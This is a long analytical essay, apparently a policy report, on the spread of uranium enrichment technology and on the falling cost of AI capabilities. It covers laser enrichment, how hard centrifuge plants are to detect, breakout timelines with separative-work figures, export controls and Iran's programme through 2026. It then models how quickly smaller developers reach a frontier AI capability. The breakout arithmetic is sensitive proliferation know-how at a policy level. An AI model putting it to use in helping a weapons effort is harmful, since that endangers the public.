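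The most important assumption in Snyder's model is how far each pass enriches the uranium. Snyder assumed a factor of 2, the bottom of Silex's claimed range of 2 to 20. This means each pass doubles the ratio of U-235 to U-238, so going from natural uranium to weapons grade takes ten or eleven passes in series, compared with three at a factor of 20. But CSIS describes the enrichment from each pass as only modest. If the factor in regular operation is below 2, the plant would be larger and use more power than Snyder estimated, and if it is well above 2, his estimates are too high.

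The energy figure also depends on lasers that perform as the model requires, and Snyder himself said it applied to "imagined designs". He thought the hardest part might be recovering the enriched gas and handling it between stages up to high enrichment. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, welcomed the study as a reason for a formal public assessment with access to the real design data. CSIS was still asking for a comprehensive public assessment after the 2025 demonstration. Snyder's numbers are best read as a description of what a good laser plant could be like if somebody managed to build one, and they don't include the cost of developing it.

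### How hard a laser plant would be to copy

The companies answer these worries by saying that laser enrichment is too difficult to spread. Global Laser Enrichment commissioned an assessment of the risk but has not published it. According to The National Interest's *Is America About to Launch a New Wave of Nuclear Proliferation?*, an expert who was allowed to read the assessment said that the greatest barrier it identified was the "significantly greater technological difficulty" of lasers compared with centrifuges. Australia's foreign ministry agreed, and thought that only a few countries had the specialised skills to make SILEX equipment.

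Both had an interest in the project going ahead. The assessment was also only seven pages long, and three of those were biographies of its authors. James Acton, a nuclear policy analyst, told The National Interest that four pages "is not a serious assessment". I would expect a company confident of its case to commission something longer. But people with no stake in SILEX also think the technology is hard to master. NTI calls it demanding and expects high-powered lasers to remain a significant obstacle for many states, and CSIS considers it well beyond the reach of terrorist groups.

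The long record of failure is better evidence than either assessment. In 2012 Goldsworthy, by then chief executive of Silex, spoke of "more than 40 years of international research and billions of dollars invested" in laser enrichment, according to the trade report *NRC licenses laser enrichment facility*. Fourteen years later there is still no commercial plant. Laser Focus World's *LASER ISOTOPE SEPARATION* (2007) reports that John Lyman of Los Alamos, who visited Silex with three IAEA representatives in February 2005, concluded that the process could not then produce significant amounts of highly enriched uranium. That finding is two decades old, and the equipment has improved a great deal since.

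Much of that record concerns profit, however. USEC gave up AVLIS because the expected return was too low, and Global Laser Enrichment blamed the market for its failure to build a plant in North Carolina. A commercial plant has to compete with centrifuges for decades, while a weapons programme needs only a few thousand SWU and can tolerate waste and breakdowns. The centrifuge also looked like a failure in 1944, but it worked within about 15 years. Laser enrichment has had more than three times as long and far more money, so a few simple ideas are less likely to be all it needs.

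Even so, the skills are becoming more common. Snyder pointed to research on separating boron isotopes for cancer treatment, and Silex has built a plant in Sydney to purify silicon for quantum computers. This work trains people in related methods, though it does not enable anyone to enrich uranium in quantity.

A working plant at Paducah could speed this up, even though its licence covers only low enrichment. It would prove that the process works on a large scale, and its staff would know how to run it. Snyder worries that people, knowledge and equipment could leak from a laser project, as centrifuge designs once did from Urenco. He also warns against judging the technology by the company's success or failure, because another country might use a different design and would not need to make a profit.

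NTI's stronger claim, that laser enrichment would "certainly lower the barrier for a motivated actor", is more confident than the evidence supports. Many countries have mastered the centrifuge, but none has shown that it can use a laser process to make even one weapon's worth of uranium. The centrifuge would be the cheaper and safer choice for a government starting today, unless that government already had an advanced laser industry or cared about concealment far more than about time and money.

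## What cheaper enrichment means for inspection and export controls

Diffusion plants were so large that they were expensive to build and very hard to hide, which helped to limit the spread of the bomb. The centrifuge removed much of that protection. Governments have since relied on secrecy, export lists and inspection, all of which work less well against a small, cheap plant than against a large one.

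### Why a small plant is hard to find

Nearly all the electricity an enrichment plant uses turns into heat. A diffusion plant draws about 10,000 watts per square metre and has to release that heat outdoors, where an infrared camera can detect it. A centrifuge plant draws about 160 watts per square metre, so in an infrared image it looks like many other industrial buildings. It also leaks very little, because the gas in most of its pipes is below atmospheric pressure and a bad joint mostly lets air in. The uranium that does escape is too faint to detect more than a few kilometres away, so testing for it helps only if inspectors already know roughly where to look.

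American officials understood early that centrifuge plants would be hard to find. In 1961, when governments were discussing a ban on producing weapons material, A. E. Cameron, a chemist at Oak Ridge, wrote that the chances of finding a centrifuge plant were "very poor" if its builders meant to hide it (Burr 2015, *The Gas Centrifuge Secret*). Union Carbide's 1960 study estimated that a small centrifuge plant would need four megawatts of power, compared with hundreds or even thousands for a diffusion plant. Industrial countries were best able to build a centrifuge plant, and according to the National Security Archive, the study found that one would also be especially hard to detect there. It found that a country with little industry would have difficulty keeping a plant completely secret.

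Secret programmes have usually been discovered because people revealed them or because purchases exposed them. An Iranian opposition group revealed Iran's plant at Natanz in 2002, and in 2003 the United States and its allies stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. A country that makes its own parts and keeps its staff loyal reveals much less about its programme.

### Breakout

A government can also build an enrichment plant openly, accept inspection, and later switch it from making reactor fuel to making weapons-grade uranium. This is called breakout, and it succeeds if the country finishes before other governments can respond. IAEA inspectors can warn of a breakout but cannot stop it, so the value of inspection depends on how much time the warning leaves other governments to act.

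Changing a diffusion plant's enrichment level took about a year, which gave inspectors plenty of time to detect the change. A centrifuge plant needs only about a day. The country may also have a stock of 4% reactor fuel, and starting from that reduces the work needed for one weapon quantity from 5,400 SWU to about 1,400. A large reactor that uses 20 tonnes of 4% fuel a year needs an enrichment plant of about 105,000 SWU a year. The table shows how long two plants would take to produce the first weapon quantity.

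| Plant | From natural uranium | From 4% fuel |
|---|---|---|
| 5,400 SWU a year (one weapon a year) | 12 months | 3 months |
| 105,000 SWU a year (fuel for one large reactor) | 19 days | 5 days |

These times leave out any changes to the plant, which could add days or weeks, and the work of turning the material into a weapon. They still show why civil plants worry inspectors. The larger plant could make about 20 weapon quantities a year from natural uranium, or about 26 in a little over four months if its operator instead fed a year's supply of reactor fuel back into it.

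The IAEA's guidelines call for inspectors to verify a country's highly enriched uranium every month, according to Al-Monitor's *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock long overdue, IAEA report says* (2025). Monthly visits would give good warning at the smaller plant but could miss an entire breakout at the larger one. Storing the enriched uranium elsewhere would add nine months to the time needed for a breakout at the smaller plant, but only two weeks at the larger one. Instruments that continuously measure flow and enrichment could alert inspectors sooner, but the country would still need only days or weeks to finish.

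Breakout is still risky because the country reveals its intentions before it has a weapon, and may then need months to build one while its enemies decide whether to attack. That may be why no country has yet tried it with a centrifuge plant under inspection.

### Why the fuel market makes a ban hard

The centrifuge is the cheapest established way to make reactor fuel, which makes it hard for governments to avoid the breakout problem by banning new enrichment plants. Power companies therefore pay for its development, and commercial plants train people to run it. Commercial interest was already an obstacle in 1960, when John McCone, the AEC's chairman, told Secretary of State Christian Herter that General Electric and Dow Chemical wanted to develop centrifuges without secrecy. McCone suggested flooding the market with cheap American fuel to discourage newcomers. Burr notes that he did not explain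 how that would restrain a government that wanted weapons.

Most countries can buy enrichment abroad for less than it costs to build a plant. But enrichment is a small part of the cost of nuclear power, so a country that paid three times the market price would add less than 10% to the cost of its nuclear electricity. A government that fears losing its supply might consider that a reasonable price for security. The market has so far been reliable, but mainly for trade between countries on good terms.

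A ban would also be unequal. The Non-Proliferation Treaty promises members without nuclear weapons access to peaceful nuclear technology, and many of them think the nuclear powers have not kept their own promise to disarm. A rule against new plants would let Urenco's owners and the nuclear powers keep their plants, while everyone else would have to give up more. International plants or guaranteed fuel supplies might be fairer, but most customers are satisfied with their present suppliers, so they have had little reason to support either.

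### The secrecy policy of 1954 to 1960

Since a ban was impractical, the United States tried to keep the technology from spreading. In 1954 Brazil secretly sent three chemists to West Germany to learn about centrifuges, and openly asked to buy three small machines from a German firm. West Germany was still under Allied occupation, and occupation law tightly limited uranium enrichment. The State Department called the sale "contrary to U.S. interests", and in November the responsible Allied board refused it. The refusal depended on a legal power over Germany that the Allies were about to lose, and Brazil got the machines a few years later, after the occupation had ended. They could have produced very little, and by 1960 a State Department official considered them "slightly obsolete".

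Zippe's work made the question more urgent. In February 1960 the AEC told other departments that a fairly cheap centrifuge plant could produce 500 kg of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for about ten weapons. It also said that about 20 countries could develop the technology. American secrecy would achieve little if the Germans and Dutch continued to publish, so Herter and McCone asked them to classify their work too. McCone doubted that anyone could keep the secret for long but thought secrecy was "worth trying".

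There were good objections to secrecy. Arthur Hartman, a State Department official, warned that it would make West Germany, which had promised not to make nuclear weapons, look as if it was secretly working on them. British officials pointed out that someone could probably build a wasteful but working set of centrifuges from what was already in print. Jacob Kistemaker, who led the Dutch programme, agreed that the Germans had published a great deal, but thought the practical know-how was still unpublished and might be worth protecting.

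The four governments reached an unwritten agreement in 1960 and 1961. The talks leaked to a trade journal, and the *New York Times* ran the story on its front page in October 1960, so the attempt at secrecy drew worldwide attention to the centrifuge. That month, *Time* reported that no expert believed such widespread knowledge could be "regulated away".

For some years, only a small group knew the technical details of centrifuges. By the end of 1966, only about 500 to 600 Americans had held clearances for centrifuge work, compared with 20,000 for gaseous diffusion and about half a million for nuclear weapons. But an AEC task force warned around January 1967 that a country might still make "significant progress" with public information. The secrecy had lasted about 15 years when one well-placed person, Khan, broke it by stealing the Dutch designs.

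### Export lists, safeguards and Resolution 1540

AEC staff recognised in 1960 that secrecy could protect only the newest designs. They also proposed safeguards on exported centrifuges and controls on the uranium trade, according to the National Security Archive. Broader export controls came after India's nuclear test in 1974, when the main exporting countries formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 1978 the group published a list of nuclear equipment that members would export only under agreed conditions. It added a list of items with both civil and military uses in 1992, after inspectors discovered how much Iraq had bought.

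Export control lists have made buying parts slower and riskier. Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and Libya had to work through middlemen, who charged more and did not always deliver good parts. But exporters cannot easily tell a weapons programme's order from an ordinary factory's, and the lists do not stop a country from making parts itself.

IAEA safeguards deal with countries that have nuclear material, however they got their equipment. Governments that ran secret weapons programmes have mostly avoided inspected plants, which suggests that inspection deters misuse of them. Until the 1990s, though, inspectors mainly checked what a country had declared. Iraq's undeclared work exposed this weakness and led to the Additional Protocol of 1997, which binds only the countries that accept it. Inspection still tends to push a determined government towards a hidden plant, and centrifuges are easier to hide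 than any earlier enrichment technology used on a large scale.

Some of the private suppliers in Khan's network worked in countries with weak laws or none. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, addressed this by requiring every state to control sensitive exports and make it a crime for private individuals to help spread nuclear weapons. Poorer countries have had trouble enforcing these rules, and the resolution does little to stop a government from helping a friendly one.

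### How much time the controls bought

Union Carbide's 1964 forecasts give a rough estimate of how long secrecy could delay a country in producing material for a weapon. Without knowledge of the American work, an advanced industrial country would need about three more years. For a country with some industry, the delay would be about two years on the National Security Archive's figures and five on those in the AEC's summary. A country with very little industry would probably not succeed at all. If these estimates were right, the secrecy agreement would have delayed most countries by at least two or three years.

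A delay of even a few years can matter a great deal if governments use it well. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, while centrifuge designs were still largely secret. By the time Khan took them, many of the countries that could have built a centrifuge plant had promised not to make weapons. Controls also help because a country that has to buy parts abroad leaves a record of orders and shipments.

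Some of this success may not be due to the controls, though. Most countries that could build centrifuges chose not to make weapons, and nobody knows how many would have decided differently if the designs had been freely available.

Kemp argues that the delay is ending, citing once-secret British studies and his own survey. If a country can make the machines at home and hide the plant, export controls have no shipments to block and inspectors don't know where to look. Controls on technology would then be "inadequate", in his view, and governments would have to focus on why countries want the bomb.

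Kemp's conclusion about controls is stronger for the long term than for today. A control that delays a badly run programme by ten years is still useful, even if it delays a well-run one by only two. But general industrial progress keeps reducing the delay, and the purchases that now reveal many programmes would stop once countries no longer needed to make them. His alternative is also difficult, because alliances and security guarantees can cost far more than inspectors and are of little use with a government, such as Iran's, that regards the guarantor as its main enemy.

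### Iran

Iran got its first centrifuge designs and parts from Khan's network in 1987 and kept the programme secret for 15 years. When the opposition group exposed Natanz in August 2002, Iran had run only small tests with uranium. It completed its first full cascade in 2006, nearly two decades after it got the designs. The 1964 study had allowed a country with very little industry about half that time.

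Technology and organisation were therefore Iran's main limits in this period. Export controls probably contributed, since the first deliveries from Khan's network were of poor quality. Iran may also have chosen the wrong centrifuge. Burr cites Kemp, who thinks Iran could have progressed better with the simpler Soviet type, but also the historian Feroz Khan, who believes the network gave Iran a head start. If Kemp is right, the stolen designs did less damage than people usually suppose.

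After 2002, outside pressure mattered more. Inspectors found experiments that Iran should have reported, and in November 2003 it suspended enrichment and agreed to wider inspections. US intelligence agencies later judged "with high confidence" that Iran had also halted a secret weapons programme that autumn, mainly because of international pressure. Iran denies ever having one. Iran's choice to hold back may have owed as much to fear of attack as to the inspectors' findings, since American troops had invaded neighbouring Iraq that March.

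Iran resumed enrichment in early 2006, and the IAEA's board reported the country to the Security Council. IAEA (2026) lists six Council resolutions between 2006 and 2010, most of which imposed or extended sanctions. Iran kept adding centrifuges throughout, but the sanctions made the programme expensive, and Iran gained relief from them in the agreement it signed in 2015.

The 2015 agreement kept Iran at least a year from having enough material for a weapon. Iran could enrich only to 3.67%, with far fewer working centrifuges, and could hold no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium hexafluoride. At 3.67%, that amount contains about 7 kg of U-235, well short of the IAEA's 25 kg threshold. Inspectors could check compliance. By 2025, verifying the agreement and the Additional Protocol cost about €10.4 million a year, almost half of it from voluntary contributions, according to the IAEA (2025).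 The agreement was the most effective restraint in the history of Iran's nuclear program because it limited both equipment and material and let outsiders check both, but it depended entirely on Iran and its opponents continuing to want it.

The United States withdrew from the nuclear deal in 2018 and brought back its sanctions. Iran stayed within the deal's limits for about a year, then exceeded them one after another. In 2021 it cut back inspectors' access and began enriching to 60%. In June 2024 its uranium stockpile was still growing and it still barred several inspectors, according to UN News' *Iran’s uranium stockpile grows following three years of denied access* (2024). A year later Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, expressed alarm at Iran's stock of more than 400 kg of highly enriched uranium (UN News, 2025).

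Inspection still worked as a means of detection, as inspectors visited Iranian plants almost daily and measured the stock as it grew. The IAEA's last estimate, for June 2025, was 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%. At 60%, this contains about 265 kg of U-235, or ten and a half times the IAEA's benchmark for one weapon. Enriching uranium to 60% takes about 98% of the separative work needed to reach weapons grade, which explains the American estimate that Iran needed less than a week to produce enough for one bomb.

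By then Iran had the technology to make weapons-grade uranium, and years of warnings from inspectors had not stopped its uranium stock from growing. The main limit was Iran's own choice, and it still did not take the last step. It may have valued the option of a weapon more than the weapon itself, as Kemp believes many countries do. It also knew that inspectors would probably notice and that Israel or the United States might then attack. Nobody outside the Iranian leadership can say how much each reason counted.

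On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that day (Weiss, 2026, *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile after losing access*). The United States attacked three sites on 22 June. By the end of the month the IAEA had withdrawn its inspectors, according to a later agency report published by Tabnak (2026, *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت*). On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

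Diplomacy then moved slowly. In September 2025 Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on steps towards resuming inspections. Iran took none of them and ended the agreement in November, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. The old UN sanctions had returned in September. The IAEA's board delayed reporting its June 2025 finding to the Security Council to give Iran time to change course, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). It voted to report the finding on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to three with eight abstentions, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Russia and China can veto any action by the Council. The board took nearly 15 months to report its finding, and a small programme can break out in less time than that.

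By then there had been a second war. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The heaviest fighting ended in April, but in June the IAEA's overall assessment of the nuclear programme had hardly changed, according to Shafaq News.

The agency reported in November that inspectors could not account for the 440.9 kg, or for another 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Grossi wrote that the agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of its declared material, which is not evidence that it had. The agency did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was, or whether it held any uranium. In recent months, inspectors had visited only one Iranian site, the Bushehr power station.

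Sanctions had not stopped Iran from enriching uranium, but the strikes destroyed or badly damaged its three main enrichment plants, and Iranian officials have said that the country no longer enriches. In October 2026 Grossi told the Security Council that the agency had seen no sign of repairs at the damaged sites since June 2025, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). Without working centrifuges, Iran cannot enrich its 60% uranium further.

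But bombing cannot remove what Iranian engineers know, and much of the stock may have survived. The IAEA believes more than 200 kg of the uranium enriched to 60% remains at one site. A plant starting with this material would need only about a fiftieth of the capacity of one starting with natural uranium, so it would be even harder to find than an ordinary small centrifuge plant. The agency can check satellite images of known sites for signs of rebuilding, but a new plant could be built somewhere else.

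The strikes also ended the inspections that could have measured their effect. The US State Department is now offering $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, which is more than the cost of a year's verification under the 2015 agreement. People may again be the best source, as they were in 2002, but an informant cannot measure a stock of uranium every month.

Iran now treats inspection as a danger. Its diplomats claim that inspectors' findings could help its enemies choose targets, and military action has twice followed IAEA findings. The Jewish Press' *Debunking Iran’s Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026), an editorial hostile to Iran, argues that openness is the surest protection against attack. Near-daily inspections did not protect Iran in June 2025, which weakens that argument, although Iran had also built up a large stock of uranium enriched to 60% and left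 inspectors' questions about undeclared sites unanswered. Other governments may conclude that inspection is of little use if their enemies might bomb them anyway.

Iran's position in late 2026 therefore depends mostly on military force and its leaders' choices. It has lost its main plants, and any attempt to rebuild them could bring another attack. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio also credits economic pressure, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*, but Iran built up its programme under earlier sanctions. Iran refuses to readmit inspectors to the bombed sites while the threat of war continues, and its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, has called giving up the enriched uranium a "red line". Iran's engineers have already built large centrifuge plants, so if its new leaders decide that only a weapon will prevent a third war, the main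 technical obstacle will be building a much smaller plant without being caught.

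## The falling cost of a fixed AI capability

Enriching uranium for one weapon takes the same separative work today as in 1945, but training an AI model to a given level of ability takes less computing every year, and the computing also gets cheaper. A much smaller developer may therefore be able to afford, in a few years, a capability that only the richest can afford now. The delay depends on the yearly saving, which the main estimates put at a factor of between 3 and about 60.

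### Training compute

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a program with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, computers process text and repeatedly adjust the parameters until the model predicts the text well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. More training compute generally produces a more capable model, provided the developer has enough good data and people who can manage such a large engineering project.

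The cost of a given result falls partly because chips improve. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) report that the amount of computing a dollar buys on chips used for AI doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Methods also improve, so the same result takes fewer operations. In image recognition, the compute needed for a fixed accuracy halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022.

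These two trends multiply. Over four years, hardware at that pace gives four times as much computing per dollar, and better methods cut the computing needed by a factor of about 40, so the cost should fall about 160-fold. In 2017 it cost more than $1,000 to train a program to correctly classify 93% of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard test collection. By 2021 it cost $5, a fall of about 200-fold, slightly more than the two trends predict. For language models there was less evidence when Pilz and colleagues wrote, but the company Mosaic claimed in 2022 that it could match GPT-3, a 2020 model from OpenAI, for a tenth of the original $4.6 million.

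Pilz and colleagues express the relationship as two steps:

b = f_h(i) and p = f_a(b), so p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money a developer spends on training compute, b is the number of operations that money buys, and p is the performance of the finished model. The function f_h describes the hardware, and f_a describes the methods, or algorithmic efficiency. Both improve with time, so the same spending produces a better model each year.

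Performance here means something a developer can measure directly, such as how accurately the model predicts the next word of a text. A capability is something the model can do in the world, such as writing working code. Performance tends to rise smoothly with compute, but a capability can appear abruptly, so a developer may not know beforehand which training run will produce a dangerous capability.

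### The access effect and the performance effect

When efficiency improves, a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. They also describe a performance effect, in which every developer gets more performance from its existing budget. The richest developer benefits from the performance effect as much as anyone, so it can stay ahead while others reach its older capabilities.

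Suppose it takes 10²⁶ FLOP in year 0 to develop a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software. Only the leading developer has that much compute, while a smaller developer has 10²⁴ FLOP. The compute required then falls by a factor of three each year, and neither developer's compute budget changes. The table gives all amounts in units of 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Year | Compute needed for the capability | Smaller developer's budget | Compute that would match the leader's budget using year 0 methods |
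|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 1 | 33 | 1 | 300 |
| 2 | 11 | 1 | 900 |
| 3 | 3.7 | 1 | 2,700 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 1 | 8,100 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 1 | 24,300 |

The smaller developer gets the capability early in the fifth year. By then the leader can train a model that would have cost 100 times its budget in year 0, so it is as far ahead as before.

Whether that lead protects anyone depends on the capability. In this example, the leader could use its newer models to find the flaws and help software companies fix them before the smaller developer's model can exploit them. Pilz and colleagues warn that in other fields, such as biotechnology, attack may be much easier than defence, so the leader's better model might help very little. The lead also shrinks where performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so spending more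 no longer makes them noticeably better.

The time available to prepare for a dangerous capability runs from when the leading developer discovers it to when a smaller developer reaches it. Pilz and colleagues therefore want large developers, who will usually encounter dangerous capabilities first, to test for them and tell governments what they find.

### How long a smaller developer waits

Let C be the compute a capability needs when the leader first reaches it, and let the requirement fall by a factor g each year. After t years the capability needs C/gᵗ. A developer with 1/k of the leader's compute budget can afford C/k, so it arrives when gᵗ = k:

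t = ln k / ln g

| Yearly fall in required compute (g) | A tenth of the leader's budget | A hundredth | A thousandth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 16 times | 0.8 years | 1.7 years | 2.5 years |
| 60 times | 0.6 years | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |

The wait depends on the logarithm of the developer's budget, so each tenfold cut in the budget adds the same amount of time. It adds about two years if the cost falls by a factor of 3 each year, and less than seven months if the cost falls by a factor of 60.

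A ratio of 100 is realistic. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023. In the third quarter of 2026 it was spending at a rate of close to $40 billion a year. A company with Anthropic's 2023 budget would therefore have about a ninetieth of Anthropic's current budget. These totals are only a rough guide to k, which compares what two developers can put into a single training run.

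The formula leaves out several things that would shorten the wait. If k compares budgets in dollars and hardware improvements double computing per dollar every two years, the 4.2 years in the table become 3.2. A smaller developer may also raise more money. If its budget doubles every year while methods improve by a factor of three per year, the combined gain is a factor of six per year, and the developer arrives after 2.6 years.

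Secrecy, by contrast, lengthens the times in the table. The formula assumes that everyone learns of a better method at once, but leading developers employ many of the best researchers and keep much of their work secret. If each improvement takes a year to leak out, every figure increases by a year.

The leader's growing budget doesn't change how long the smaller developer waits for existing capabilities, but it lengthens the wait for new ones, because each new capability starts with a larger k. Suppose the leader's spending grows fourfold a year, as Anthropic's has, and the smaller developer's stays the same. If required compute falls by a factor of three each year, the wait for the leader's newest capability gets about 15 months longer every year. If it falls by a factor of 16, existing capabilities can spread quickly, but the wait for the newest one still gets six months longer every year.

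### Estimates of the yearly saving

The usual figure for language models has been a factor of 3 a year, from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and others. The study covered models released between 2012 and 2023, and it looked only at pre-training, the first and traditionally largest stage of training. The figure is now mainly of historical interest, because developers have since put far more effort into the later stages, which teach a model to follow instructions and to reason through a problem before answering.

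Models soon score almost full marks on a new AI test, or benchmark, so researchers can rarely compare an old model with a recent one on the same test. To make a newer estimate despite this, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) joined 38 benchmarks into one scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. They gave each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and chose the values that best predicted the scores. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

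They then related capability to training compute, F:

C = s·ln F + b

The slope s measures how much capability extra compute buys, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. With a slope of 0.168, a developer could keep C the same while cutting compute by this factor each year:

g = exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

By the same calculation, capability at constant compute rises by about 0.3 units a year (the performance effect), roughly half the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, two OpenAI models from 2025.

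The slope is the weak point, because measuring it required groups of models that differed in size but shared the same methods and data, and Ho and colleagues had only three. All three groups came from Meta's Llama series and had four models each. Two gave yearly savings of 4 and 5 times, and the third gave 20 times. Allowing for the error in each, the saving could be anywhere from 1 to 50 times a year. A developer with a hundredth of the leader's budget would wait 14 months to reach the same capability if the saving is 50 times a year, but would never reach it if the saving is 1 time, since the cost would not fall.

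A simpler method doesn't require a slope. The researcher picks a score, finds the least compute any model had used to reach it by each date, and measures how fast that minimum falls. For models released between 2023 and 2025, it fell by a median factor of 16 a year across different scores, and by a weighted average factor of nearly 60. This method measures catching up, so it is closer to a smaller developer's situation than an estimate based on the most capable models. A developer that is catching up knows the goal is possible and can often learn from the leader's published methods or its models' answers.

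But the individual results behind those two figures range from about 2 times a year to about 30,000. Some of the trend lines depend on only two or three models, and an early model that used compute wastefully makes every later one look efficient. Leaving out two very large models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, lowers the average from 57 to 44 but doesn't change the median of 16. The median is therefore the safer figure, though it may still be too high, because newer developers train with the current benchmarks in mind and some test questions may have leaked into the training data.

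Epoch AI reviewed estimates of this kind in a 2026 newsletter post and found that they range from about 1.1 to 300 times a year, including their margins of error. The rate is hard to estimate mainly because few developers publish how much compute they use, and hardly any publish it for the later stages of training. Statistical estimates can also be wrong if they assume that all laboratories have equally good methods at any one time. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting this could reduce the growth rate in one such study to as little as a ninth of the original figure.

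The post's best guess is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50. A developer with a hundredth of the leader's budget would then wait about two years, and probably between 14 months and six and a half years. This seems about as much as the evidence can support. A factor of 3 looks too low for a follower today because it leaves out the later stages of training, and a factor of 60 depends on the least reliable trend lines.

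### Better data and the effect of scale

A tenfold saving each year is hard to explain by better methods alone. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out nearly six years later. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, yet the two models have fairly similar designs.

Epoch AI's post attributes much of the gain to better data, following an argument by researcher Beren Millidge. Early language models learned from unfiltered web pages. Developers now filter the text, choose the mixture carefully, and add material that other models have written for training. They also buy exercises and examples from specialist companies, one of which, Surge AI, had revenue of more than a billion dollars. OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions on data.

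If this is right, a smaller developer saves less than one would estimate from the compute figures, because part of the cost has moved from computing to data. But the developer may find data easier to copy than a large computing centre. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether the developer can get good training data from other people's models.

Another explanation is that a few new methods save a larger share of compute at larger scales. The strongest evidence comes from experiments comparing the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer matched the LSTM's results with 6.3 times less compute at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If the trend continued to 10²³ FLOP, the Transformer and later improvements would together reduce the compute needed by a factor of more than 20,000. Most of that reduction would come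 from just two changes, the Transformer itself and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

The formula for the waiting time uses the same g for every developer. Given this result, it would underestimate the wait for a smaller developer, whose smaller training runs gain less from the same methods. Even at 10²³ FLOP, the experiments imply a saving of only 2.23 times a year. At that rate, a developer with a hundredth of the leader's budget waits nearly six years.

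The experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, however, so the result for large models depends on extrapolating the trend 100,000-fold. They also did not test better data or the later stages of training. Epoch AI's post adds that models improved over the previous year although training compute grew little, which better data explains more easily than scale does. Both explanations could be true, but neither fully explains the measured rate.

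### The price of using a model

Most people who want an AI capability pay a company to run a model instead of training one themselves. The company charges by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word, so the price of a task is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens the model reads and writes. A model that reasons at length before answering can therefore be expensive to use even if its price per token is low.

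Training cost and the cost of use can move in opposite directions. The Chinese company Alibaba released a small reasoning model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, about seven and a half months after its much larger Qwen2.5-72B. The newer model took roughly a tenth of the training compute and scores higher, but it costs more to use because its price per token is similar and it writes far more tokens for each answer.

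Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured the price of running a model through a whole test. They took per-token prices from archived web pages for April 2024 to November 2025 and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model had used. Among the models that offered the best value at the time, the price of a given score fell by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 a year. The annual factor was 5.3 for graduate-level science questions and 11.7 for competition mathematics. For repairing real software, the central estimate was 4.7, but they had so few models that the data are also consistent with no fall.

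Gundlach and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of better methods from that of cheaper chips and stronger competition. Anyone with the hardware can run an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has published, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. Prices for these models fell by a factor of about 4.6 a year. They assumed that hardware costs fall by 30% a year, a factor of 1.4, which leaves a little over 3 for better methods. The title of the source they cite instead gives a 30% improvement in performance per dollar, a factor of 1.3. With that figure, methods would account for about 3.5. Either way, the saving per use is smaller than most recent estimates of the saving in training.

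In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) found a much slower fall between January 2025 and July 2026. Zhu estimated how the prices on sale vary with capability, and then how the price of a constant level of capability changed from month to month. The price per token fell by about 40% a year, whereas a fivefold fall would be 80% and a tenfold fall 90%. Zhu's central figure ranges from 29% to 59%, depending on how one handles errors in the capability scores and whether one excludes six benchmarks whose answers may have leaked into training data.

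Part of the difference comes from what each study measures. Gundlach and colleagues tracked the best price available for a given score. Zhu's index covers the whole range of posted prices and values a gain in capability by how much more the market charges for a better model. That premium is modest, because new models usually enter at prices close to those of the models they surpass. A buyer who needs only last year's capability can save more by choosing the cheapest model that still has it.

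This cannot be the whole explanation, because Zhu also followed the cheapest models. Among those above the median capability of January 2025, the lowest price per token fell by about 37% a year, and among those above the top-quarter mark it fell by about 57%. Token use doesn't explain the difference either. Newer models tend to use more tokens, so the price of a task should fall more slowly than the price of a token, but the two studies found the reverse. The periods the studies cover may matter more. Zhu's index fell in steps during 2025, when important new models came out, and did not fall from January to July 2026. Gundlach and colleagues' data begin nine months earlier than Zhu's and end before that flat period.

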